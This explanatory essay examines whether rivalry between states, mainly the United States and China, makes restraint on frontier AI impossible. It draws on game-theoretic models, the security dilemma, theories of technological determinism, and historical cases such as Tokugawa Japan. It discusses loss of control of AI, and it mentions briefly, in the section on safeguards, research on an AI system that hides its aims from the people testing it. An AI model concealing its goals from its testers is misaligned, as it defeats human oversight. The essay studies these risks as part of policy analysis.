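# Whether rivalry between nations makes restraint on frontier AI impossible

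## What does it mean to say that a race leaves no choice?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States and China are the main centres of work on it. Some of the firms involved are aiming for superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and investments of more than 53 billion dollars (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Nobody has built such a system, and researchers do not agree on an exact definition. Many of them still fear it because it could bring loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, with catastrophic results for all sides.

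Slowing the development of frontier AI would leave more time to learn how to control it. The usual objection is that rivalry between states rules this out, because if one state slows down, another will carry on and overtake it. People who reject this objection reply that leaders who claim to have no choice have already chosen to build.

Restraint here means slowing, pausing or giving up development that an actor could carry out. It is mutual if all the main rivals hold back at once, and unilateral if only one does. Unilateral restraint is much harder to defend, so it is the better test of the claim that a race leaves no choice. Suppose state A has the chips, money and engineers to train a more powerful system than any in existence, but holds back while its rival, state B, keeps building. No treaty binds B, and A has no sign that B will follow its example. Before A decided, its advisers told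 its leaders that they had no choice but to build. What would have to be true for the advisers to be right?

In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that rushing AI rules into law would mean that the United States "will lose the race to China". Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said that "the choices our generation makes" will determine whether human civilisation survives. Both remarks appear in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. They do not quite contradict each other, because Johnson was talking about what happens to a country that slows down, and Zeng was talking about who determines the outcome. In much of the dispute, people similarly address different claims, because "no choice" can mean at least four different things, and evidence against one often does not refute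 the others.

### Four claims in one phrase

Taken literally, the phrase means that no other action was open to A. This claim can be called unavailability. It would be true if A's leaders could order a stop but development would continue anyway, for example because the companies would move abroad. Showing that A had the power to stop would refute it, and the clearest proof would be a state in the same position that did stop. Few people defend unavailability outright when discussing governments, but advisers tend to assume it without saying so when they leave an option off their list.

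In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) discusses a memorandum that W. G. Nicholson wrote in March 1903 for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, Nicholson reasoned, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. He concluded that the balance favoured building. Nicholson never listed the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. But if Russia was going to build anyway, the missing case was irrelevant, and Nicholson's comparison of the two cases in which Russia built still holds.

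A second claim is that A could hold back but would be irrational to do so. To refute this, one would have to show that, when B was building, holding back served A's own values at least as well as building would have, given the evidence A had. If a state does hold back, a defender of the claim can always say that it must have wanted something else all along, but then no behaviour could ever count against the claim. Evidence of what A wanted therefore has to come from something other than the choice it made, such as private debates among its leaders.

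Displacement is the claim that rivals push aside any actor that holds back, taking its markets, influence or territory until only builders remain. Johnson's remark is an example. The claim is about what happens after a state makes its choice, so it could be true even if the state chose freely and for good reasons. A single state that held back and kept its place would refute the claim that displacement always follows. Testing the weaker claim that it usually follows requires a count of cases, including those in which a state held back and little happened. Either version must specify what the state would be displaced from, how to measure that, and by when it would happen.

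The remaining claim is futility, that A's holding back would not change what gets built. Elon Musk warned about AI for years before founding his own AI company. In June 2025 he said that "it's happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets this remark beside the reasoning of an imagined researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that OpenAI would go on if he or she left, and that Google would go on if OpenAI closed. Refuting futility would require showing that the systems came later, or were weaker or safer, because A stayed out. That could happen if B had been copying A's methods, or if B was hurrying only because A was. A delay alone counts only if "what gets built" includes when it gets built, and people who make the claim seldom specify. Even where futility is true, it gives nobody a reason to build. Musk gave a separate reason for building,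 that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

The arguments from irrationality, displacement and futility all depend on A being able to hold back. A could not be displaced for holding back, for example, if it had no way to do so. Anyone who makes these arguments therefore accepts that A literally had a choice, and is arguing about how holding back would hurt A or what it would achieve. A company that says it must build because it would be more careful than its rivals cannot also argue futility, since it claims that its presence changes what gets built.

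Sorting an argument this way often shows where to question it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the United States "cannot simply stop" developing AI while China continues. "Cannot" here most naturally means displacement, because his reason is that democracies need enough strength to deter attack. But he also asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination, a question that anyone who asserts displacement must answer.

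### Payoffs, dominant strategies and equilibrium

People who call restraint irrational usually rely on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A two-player game lists each player's possible moves and gives each player a payoff for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is by that player's own standards. If a government cares about foreign lives or its reputation as well as its power, its payoffs reflect all of these. In the games below, each state can hold back or build, and the payoffs run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). They only rank the outcomes, so a payoff of 4 does not mean an outcome is twice as good as one with a payoff of 2.

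A dominant strategy is a move that is best for a player whatever the other player does. A move is dominant for A if it is A's better move both when B holds back and when B builds. An equilibrium is a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing its own move alone. Each of the four cells in the table is an equilibrium if A would not gain by switching while B stays put, and B would not gain by switching while A stays put.

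Roussel and colleagues point out that this method finds stable outcomes and does not predict which move the other player will make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* likewise distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether the theory predicts how people behave. A game also cannot show that restraint is unavailable, because every table below has a row in which A holds back, and without that row there would be no game to analyse.

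### Four games

The prisoner's dilemma is the game that people most often have in mind when they say that racing is forced on everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), it goes back to work that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher did at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners. Each does better to confess whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. With AI in place of confessions, and A's payoff first in each cell:

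| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for building. If B builds, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for building. Building is therefore dominant for A, and since the table is symmetrical, it is dominant for B too. The only equilibrium, where neither state gains by switching alone, is that both build, although both would prefer that neither did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for this argument each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so A does not have to guess what B intends. If the two play only once, a promise from B would not help, because A would do better to build even if it believed the promise.

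The payoffs carry the whole weight of the conclusion, then, and it pays to look at where they come from. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which economy $i$, facing rival $j$, has the security payoff

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j, \qquad \psi > 0,$$

where $m$ stands for AI capability and $\psi$ for how bitter the rivalry is. An economy that pauses alone lets its own $m$ fall behind, and its payoff goes down. The formula has no term for loss of control. The paper's reason is that domination by an opponent is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a prospective one, which is an arguable view of the dangers. Still, whoever writes down that payoff has already decided that pausing alone is a loss.

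The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters keep their posts, they will catch a stag, but a hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets the rabbit and spoils the hunt for the rest.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each state now prefers mutual restraint to building alone. A does best to hold back if B holds back (4 against 3) and to build if B builds (2 against 1), so neither move is dominant. Mutual restraint (4, 4) and a mutual race (2, 2) are both equilibria, because neither state would gain by switching on its own. In the other two cells, each state would gain by changing its move. Which equilibrium the states reach depends on what each expects of the other, so a believable promise matters a great deal here.

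Writers disagree about which of these two games fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that global AI competition as a whole looks more like a stag hunt, since one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. The benefits of cooperation they describe are mostly trade and the avoidance of dangerous misunderstandings. Their account fits much of the AI economy, but it does not address the concern of a government that thinks the first superintelligence will determine who has power over whom.

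Babic and Wong illustrate the game of chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers race their cars towards a cliff. The first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves, both die.

| Chicken | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this game, the worst outcome for each state is that both build. A does best to build if B holds back (4 against 3) and to hold back if B builds (2 against 1), and the same is true of B. Neither mutual restraint nor a mutual race is an equilibrium, because either state would gain by switching. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one state builds and the other holds back, because either state would lose by switching. AI would fit this game if a headlong race between two builders were likely to end in loss of control, but a state could tolerate coming second to a single,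 more careful builder.

In harmony, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

| Harmony | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, A gets 4 for holding back and 3 for building. If its rival builds, A gets 2 for holding back and 1 for building. Holding back is dominant for both states. Only the cell 4, 4 passes the test, because in every other cell at least one state is building and would gain by stopping. States would be in this game if each thought that having its own system was more dangerous to itself than not having it.

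Set side by side, the four games differ in A's answers to two questions.

| | A's best move if B holds back | A's best move if B builds | Is "A holds back, B builds" an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | build | build | no, A would switch |
| Stag hunt | hold back | build | no, both would switch |
| Chicken | build | hold back | yes |
| Harmony | hold back | hold back | no, B would switch |

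In the test case B is building, so whether restraint is irrational for A depends only on the second question. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt give the same answer, which is that A should build. Which of the two games describes AI matters a great deal for mutual restraint, but hardly at all for a state that is sure its rival will keep building. To defend restraint by such a state as rational, one has to argue either that its payoffs resemble those of chicken or harmony once the rival builds, or that its restraint might change what the rival does later, which a one-move game cannot show. The two states may also have different payoffs, so that A's fit one of these games and B's fit another.

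*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states that have no authority above them, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements. This criticism applies most strongly where there is an agreement to enforce. There is none in the test case, where the small tables mainly show which comparison a claim depends on.

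### The security dilemma

Jervis uses the security dilemma to explain why states that want only to keep what they have come to fear each other so much, which a table of payoffs leaves open. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars, but few of the measures states take are so harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid the coasts and cut off the trade of any other coastal state. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, protested that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet did threaten Britain, but Germany's colonies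 and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

The dilemma is much more severe for some states than for others. Jervis puts most weight on how badly a state fares if it holds back while the other side does not, which is A's payoff in the test case. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria lived in the same lawless system but had strong powers on every side, and would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed itself. A state that can survive being cheated can let its rival move first and then respond. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match their actual position.

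Jervis also argues that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With general-purpose AI, the two kinds of preparation probably look much alike. A model that finds holes in software is useful both to people who want to patch them and to people who want to break in, and a rival who can see only that A is training a larger model cannot tell what A wants it for.

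### When the winner can lose too

An AI race differs from the battleship race because the country that finishes first may not be the winner. In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, described the classic arms race as one in which both sides spend and neither gains on the other, but whichever stops alone loses. A country that did pull ahead in such a race could at least enjoy its victory. With advanced AI, Grace wrote, the winner may be the AI itself. Roussel and colleagues call loss of control a public cost because it would fall on the developer and the rival alike. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because he trusts his own footing more than Bob's. The shared danger does not settle the test case by itself, because there the rival is already racing. A has to weigh how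 much its own racing would add to the risk of losing control against how much it would lose by finishing second. Governments may misjudge that trade-off, or may knowingly accept the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

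## Why might competition decide the outcome whatever leaders want?

In the games above, the payoffs depend on what each government wants, so a government that changed its view of the danger it faced might play differently. A harsher argument turns the displacement claim into a theory of history in which leaders' wishes hardly matter. If states that build powerful technology push aside those that do not, the builders will end up running the world even if most leaders would have preferred to hold back.

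Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument for states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argues that states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can protect them or enforce their agreements. Two processes then push them towards behaving alike, whether or not anyone is wise or ambitious. One is selection, in which states that look after themselves badly lose wealth and territory, and occasionally their independence. The other is imitation, in which states copy whatever seems to work for the most successful. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, Japan and the main powers of continental Europe copied its general staff, the permanent body of officers who planned its wars.

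Britain and the United States did not copy the Prussian general staff at the time. Waltz explained that they were outside the immediate arena of competition, so even among strong states the pressure to imitate depended on a state's position. In a 1986 reply to his critics, he wrote that structures "shape and shove" states but do not determine what they do.

Selection of this kind seems to need at least one aggressor. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argues that states would compete even without one. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that great powers can all do each other military harm, that no state can be certain what another intends, that each wants above all to survive, and that each acts rationally. Even if no state is greedy, a state that cannot call for help and cannot rule out an attack is safest when it is much stronger than everyone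 else, so it takes its chances to gain on its rivals, and they do the same. In the test case, A may believe that B is peaceful today, but it cannot know what B's leaders will want once they have a far more powerful AI system than anyone else. On Mearsheimer's reasoning, that uncertainty is enough to make A build.

Alexander Wendt had already disputed the claim that anarchy leads states to compete in "Anarchy is what states make of it" (1992). He pointed out that a state cannot work out whom to fear from anarchy and the distribution of weapons alone. British missiles meant something different to the United States than Soviet missiles did. Wendt imagines two actors meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and over many rounds they teach each other to be enemies or friends. If states learned to treat each other as threats in this way, they can in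 principle unlearn it, and Wendt thought the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to do so.

He did not think this was easy, because a state surrounded by suspicion cannot end it just by wanting to. He also accepted that one predator can force everybody else to arm if it appears before the others have learned to defend one another. His argument therefore cannot assure A about B, which may be building because it wants to dominate or because it is afraid of A. But it does show that A need not assume the worst of B just because it cannot be certain of B, much as the United States does not race Britain despite lacking certainty about it.

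### Selection applied to technology

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applied the idea of selection to technology in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most historians and sociologists of technology used the term as an insult. When they studied how particular people designed the bicycle or the aeroplane, they found dead ends, rival visions and decisions that could have gone differently. Dafoe thought they had dismissed the larger pattern too quickly and proposed a mechanism that could produce it.

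Dafoe calls the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Any group can ignore a new technology, but sooner or later one group uses it to become richer or stronger. Its neighbours must then adopt the technology or lose resources to that group. Critics of determinism often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe answered in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

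Wars are rare, so most of this pressure has to come from leaders imagining what would happen to a country that fell behind, and changing course before any enemy arrives. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, where aircraft designers test models against the conditions they expect and discard bad designs before any plane crashes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly shapes its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot and that a more global culture may have changed how selection works, but he added that warnings about falling behind an adversary are still very powerful in domestic politics.

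The most important condition on the theory is scale. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study events closely tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find necessity, and he thinks both can be right. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some attribute ripples to wind or thrown stones, while another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. All of these causes are real, but the tide explains little about any particular ripple. Likewise, the theory explains little about one government's decision on one generation of AI systems, which is a small event on the scale where the theory works best.

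Dafoe's first evidence is that, over the centuries, people have travelled faster, put up taller buildings and used more energy. Competition need not be the cause of these trends, since people may simply like to travel faster. A case from the historian Thomas Hughes shows the effect of competition more directly. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its traditions of local government, until war made them too costly and the country moved to a national grid. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this was the Second World War, but in his paper it is the First, which fits better with Parliament's decision to set up the grid in 1926. Even here, Britain had kept its local stations for decades before competition forced the change. To test the theory properly, Dafoe wanted a society that had deliberately gone against the demands of military competition, and he found one in Japan.

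### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, wanted a stable feudal order with the samurai at the top. In the version Dafoe gave to 80,000 Hours, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. Japan stayed largely closed to the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, and demanded that Japan open to trade. He said he would return the next year with more ships.

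After fifteen years of upheaval, the shogunate fell in 1868, and the new government, ruling in the emperor's name, set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan had a real choice about guns, but that the choice was "time limited" and lasted only until the West forced a different one. As Wiblin remarked, the sea gave Japan much more time than a state on the Asian steppes would have had.

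Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) did much to make the story of Japan forgetting firearms famous, but specialists in Japanese history have objected that the guns never went away. The shogunate and the regional lords kept arsenals, and gunsmiths kept working on a smaller scale. David Howell's "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009) describes villages full of guns, which farmers used to drive wild animals off their crops. After the shogunate put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two hundred years, and that alone would explain why its armies did little to improve their weapons.

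If the historians are right, Japan is a weaker example of restraint than it first appears, because a state that neglects weapons in peacetime has not given up anything it badly wanted. It is also a weaker example of a country punished for restraint. Perry's advantage came from steam power and the factories behind it, which were not available for any shogun to accept or refuse in the 1630s. A Japan that had kept all its gunsmiths making muskets would still have faced steamships in 1853. The serious harm came from seclusion, a policy that covered far more than guns and made Japan miss two centuries of foreign industry and science.

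Japan's later history is also better evidence that competition makes states imitate their rivals than that it eliminates them. Japan signed treaties on bad terms and its government fell, but the country stayed independent, and in 1905 it defeated Russia, a European great power. It had closed a gap of many decades in about fifty years. This is evidence against the claim that a state that falls behind cannot recover, though Japan was lucky that the first fleet to arrive wanted trade.

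### The fish farms

Dafoe's theory explains why societies end up with powerful tools. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, focused more on what they lose in the process. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he took the name of a god who demanded child sacrifice from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for contests in which competitors all give up something they all value. Whenever a competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing some other good, those who sacrifice it prosper and those who refuse die out. The survivors end up in roughly the same positions relative to each other as before, but without the good they gave up.

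One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns 1,000 dollars a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake one dollar. A filter that removes the waste costs 300 dollars a month to run. If $k$ farms run without a filter, a farm's monthly profit is

$$1000 - k - 300f,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the farm runs a filter and 0 if it does not. With filters everywhere, each farm earns 700 dollars. A single owner who switches his off earns 999, while the others drop to 699. If everybody follows him, nobody earns anything. Switching off is a dominant strategy, since it saves 300 dollars and costs the owner only one.

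For AI, the filter would be the time and money that a developer spends on making its systems safe. An owner who keeps his filter on always earns 299 dollars less than he could, but he loses money only once more than 700 other farms have switched theirs off. Until then, he earns less than those farms but stays in business. Competition of this kind always lowers the earnings of those who show restraint, but they "die out" only once their profit is gone.

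Alexander knew this, and asked why the world was not already much worse. Part of his answer was that people often have more resources than they need to survive, and can spend some on things that do not help them compete. He also pointed to physical limits on what competitors can sacrifice, to the fact that firms and governments often have to please people in order to win, and to coordination, meaning laws and agreements that bind everybody. He feared that technology would weaken the first three. He hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and was powerful enough to end such contests for good.

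### Simultaneous invention and failed restraint

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make the boldest recent case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

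Barnett and colleagues first point to inventions that different people made separately at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such duplicates were the normal pattern in science and single discoveries the exception. On a larger scale, Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, professional armies and cities on a grid.

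This is good evidence that restraint is futile in one setting. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to find the process, and nobody was asking either of them to stop. A list of duplicate inventions also leaves out whatever nobody chose to pursue, because there are no patents to compare. And the number of people who could duplicate an invention depends on its cost. Hall could work with modest equipment, whereas a frontier AI system needs chips and money on a scale that few organisations have, so if one withdraws, a much larger share of those who could do the work is lost. One withdrawal matters less as computing gets cheaper. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the basic ideas behind neural networks had to wait for affordable computing, and that once it was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment,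 somebody would have found them.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes that societies converge on the same technologies. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Draught animals were scarce in the Americas, but people can push carts, and the Incas used llamas to carry loads but never to pull them. The Greeks built a geared computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until the fourteenth century AD. *No True Scotland* collects more such divergences among premodern societies and infers that technology has more viable branches than people assume, though it acknowledges that these cases may tell us little about modern times.

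These examples refute the idea that every useful technology appears as soon as it can. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's view, which is that a society will go without a useful tool until a stronger rival arrives. The Aztecs met such a rival in 1519, and their capital fell two years later. Smallpox and Cortés's local allies were responsible for much of the defeat, so it can't be blamed on a lack of carts, but the Aztecs did not have fifty years to catch up.

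The second body of evidence in the Mechanize essay is a list of failed attempts at restraint. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press with licences and censorship, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In all three cases, though, a government was trying to keep a technology from others, and Britain and the United States kept using the technologies they restricted. The examples show how hard it is to stop others, which is a reason to doubt that B can be kept from building, but they provide almost no evidence about whether A can stop itself.

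Barnett and colleagues discuss technologies that societies gave up or nearly gave up. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do much the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning seems to them a real counterexample, but a state that cloned people would wait many decades for any competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They therefore make a narrower claim than the picture of the stream suggests, which is that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

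Drago objects that nothing could refute this, because any technology that people gave up will count afterwards as one whose advantages were not decisive. The objection is fair when the only evidence of a technology's advantage is that people adopted it. It is less fair about cloning, where anyone could have cited the long wait for benefits beforehand. A determinist can meet the objection by saying in advance how large an advantage must be, and how soon it must arrive, to be decisive. Barnett and colleagues do not give figures for either. They say that a nation which does not adopt AI will "quickly fall far behind", but A in the test case has only stopped training more powerful systems. It could go on using every system that already exists, and might even buy access to B's.

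### An inevitable technology at an avoidable time

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology they cannot prevent. This matters because even if superintelligence is certain to arrive some day, whether anyone knows how to control it could depend on when it does.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described believer in technological determinism, makes this point with the British Empire. The empire was always going to break up, because a small country could not afford to run it for ever. But Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while in India independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Saying that all three reached the same end leaves out most of what mattered to the people involved. The reply also answers the image of the stream by pointing out that plenty of water sits in lakes and glaciers far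 above the sea, some of it frozen for a million years. It mentions the Amish, who have kept their way of life among richer and better-equipped neighbours. They can do so because the United States defends them and leaves them alone, so their survival is better evidence about life inside a protective state than about life between rival states.

The order in which technologies are developed may be as open to choice as the timing. Drago argues that at a given level of technology people can, for example, decide to develop defences against cyberattack before new means of attack. His main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal, and the subsidies changed which option was efficient. That change took decades, however, and governments did not expect a neighbour's use of coal in the meantime to make them lose a war.

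Dafoe gives the seatbelt as a clearer example, since people could have invented it before the car. He supports developing safeguards early, but told 80,000 Hours that such efforts often achieve less than their supporters hope. Someone has to find two workable paths that others are not already taking and foresee where each leads. The market may also produce the safeguard anyway. Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train a model to behave as they want. Dafoe suggested that without these researchers, companies might have developed the method perhaps two years later, because an assistant that ignores its users does not sell. He therefore favours work on problems that companies do not have to solve to sell today's products, such as a system that hides its aims from the people testing it.

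Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They offer this short gap, roughly two years, as a sign of inevitability. Someone who needs two more years to finish a safeguard could instead read it as a sign that people have some control over timing, which is what they most need.

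### How fast and how harsh?

In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, the Marxist philosopher Christopher Bertram builds a similar theory of history on competition between societies, but he claims only that a higher level of technology increases the chance that a state or culture will survive. Suppose, to use an invented number, that declining some technology leaves a society with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each generation. Its chance of surviving ten generations is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, and its chance of surviving thirty is about 4 per cent. A historian who looked back over a thousand years would find hardly any such societies left and might conclude that they never had a choice, even though a leader in any one generation could have declined the technology and left the society with a 90 per cent chance of surviving that generation.

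States seem to disappear rarely. Waltz himself remarked that few states die while many firms do. In 1979 he asked which would still exist in a hundred years, a group of states that included the United States, the Soviet Union and Uganda, or a group of companies that included Ford and IBM, and he bet on the states. Of those states, only the Soviet Union has since disappeared, and it did so without being conquered by a rival, after decades of keeping up in an arms race. Companies are much more exposed because they can lose their investors and best engineers within months, so an executive has more reason than a president to fear being displaced.

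Selection also needs a large population and many rounds, in which weaker members drop out and others replace them. A contest between two or three large states over a few years offers almost nothing to select from, and probably no time for any of them to drop out. Imitation and anticipation can still work at that speed, but they depend on leaders deciding which rival to copy and which future to fear, and leaders can get this wrong. At this scale, the determinist is predicting what frightened leaders will do rather than describing a force that acts whatever leaders want.

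In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed another layer of selection above military and economic competition. A civilisation can beat all its rivals and still perish because its environment cannot sustain it, and losing control of AI would be the same kind of failure.

Competition would leave no room for restraint, even for a few years, if the first state to reach some level of AI could quickly disarm or dominate the others. The fact that few states were destroyed in the past would then be no reassurance, because losing once would be enough. A state that had held back would need to notice that its rival was pulling dangerously ahead, resume its own work, and get far enough to resist before the rival could use its advantage. Japan had time to catch up in this way after 1853, but the Aztecs did not after the Spanish arrived. Two large states that watch each other closely and already have advanced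 AI industries start from a far better position than either, unless frontier progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months gives as much advantage as a lead of centuries once did.

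## Is racing the best move whatever the rival does?

If a lead of a few months could decide who dominates whom, state A has a strong reason to build, but also reason to fear what it would build in a hurry. Since 2016, several researchers have modelled this trade-off. In the models below, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. A's best move when B holds back varies between models. When B builds, as in the test case, A's best move in most of them is to build too, largely because of one assumption about how much danger A would add by joining in.

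### Trading safety for speed

Most later models build on "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, and its system avoids disaster with probability $s$. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they do not mind who wins) to 1 (they are bitter enemies). If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, which implies that the disaster hits them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes.

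Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is then worth about $s - \Delta$ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The laggard overtakes whenever $es > \Delta$, so the safest the leader can be without losing the race is

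$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or full safety if its lead is larger than $e$. Between bitter enemies, a leader whose advantage is a tenth of what complete safety would cost in speed can afford a safety level of only 0.1. Nine such races in ten would end in disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra rivals can raise the danger, and that better information about capabilities raises it too. A worked case shows how. Let the teams be bitter enemies, and let chance give each a capability anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster is then:

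| | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

When more teams compete, the leader's advantage over the runner-up shrinks. Knowing how capable a rival is also does harm, because two teams that know they are nearly level will drop almost all their precautions, whereas teams that don't know where their rivals stand will take moderate precautions. This complicates the case for more openness between rivals, although it doesn't concern information about whether a rival is keeping a promise.

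Two features of this model strongly favour racing. First, it has no option to stop, since some team builds the system even when teams choose the most care. Second, a disaster is worth 0, and a bitter enemy also gets 0 when its rival wins safely, so one that expects to lose has nothing to fear from gambling.

### Adding the option to stop

A model with four numbers is enough to remove both features. Let $p$ be the chance that whoever builds first loses control, $W$ the value of winning, $L$ the value of losing to a rival that keeps control, and $D$ the value of doom, which is negative. If nobody builds, nothing changes and both states get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. A's expected payoffs are:

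| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | $0$ | $(1-p)L + pD$ |
| A builds | $(1-p)W + pD$ | $(1-p)\frac{W+L}{2} + pD$ |

When B holds back, A does better to hold back too if $(1-p)W + pD$ is less than 0. Rearranged, that condition is

$$p > \frac{W}{W + |D|}.$$

Below this crossover the game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that losing is at least as bad as winning is good. Above it the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. So a government can prefer a mutual stop to building alone even if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely, as long as it thinks catastrophe would be much worse than winning would be good.

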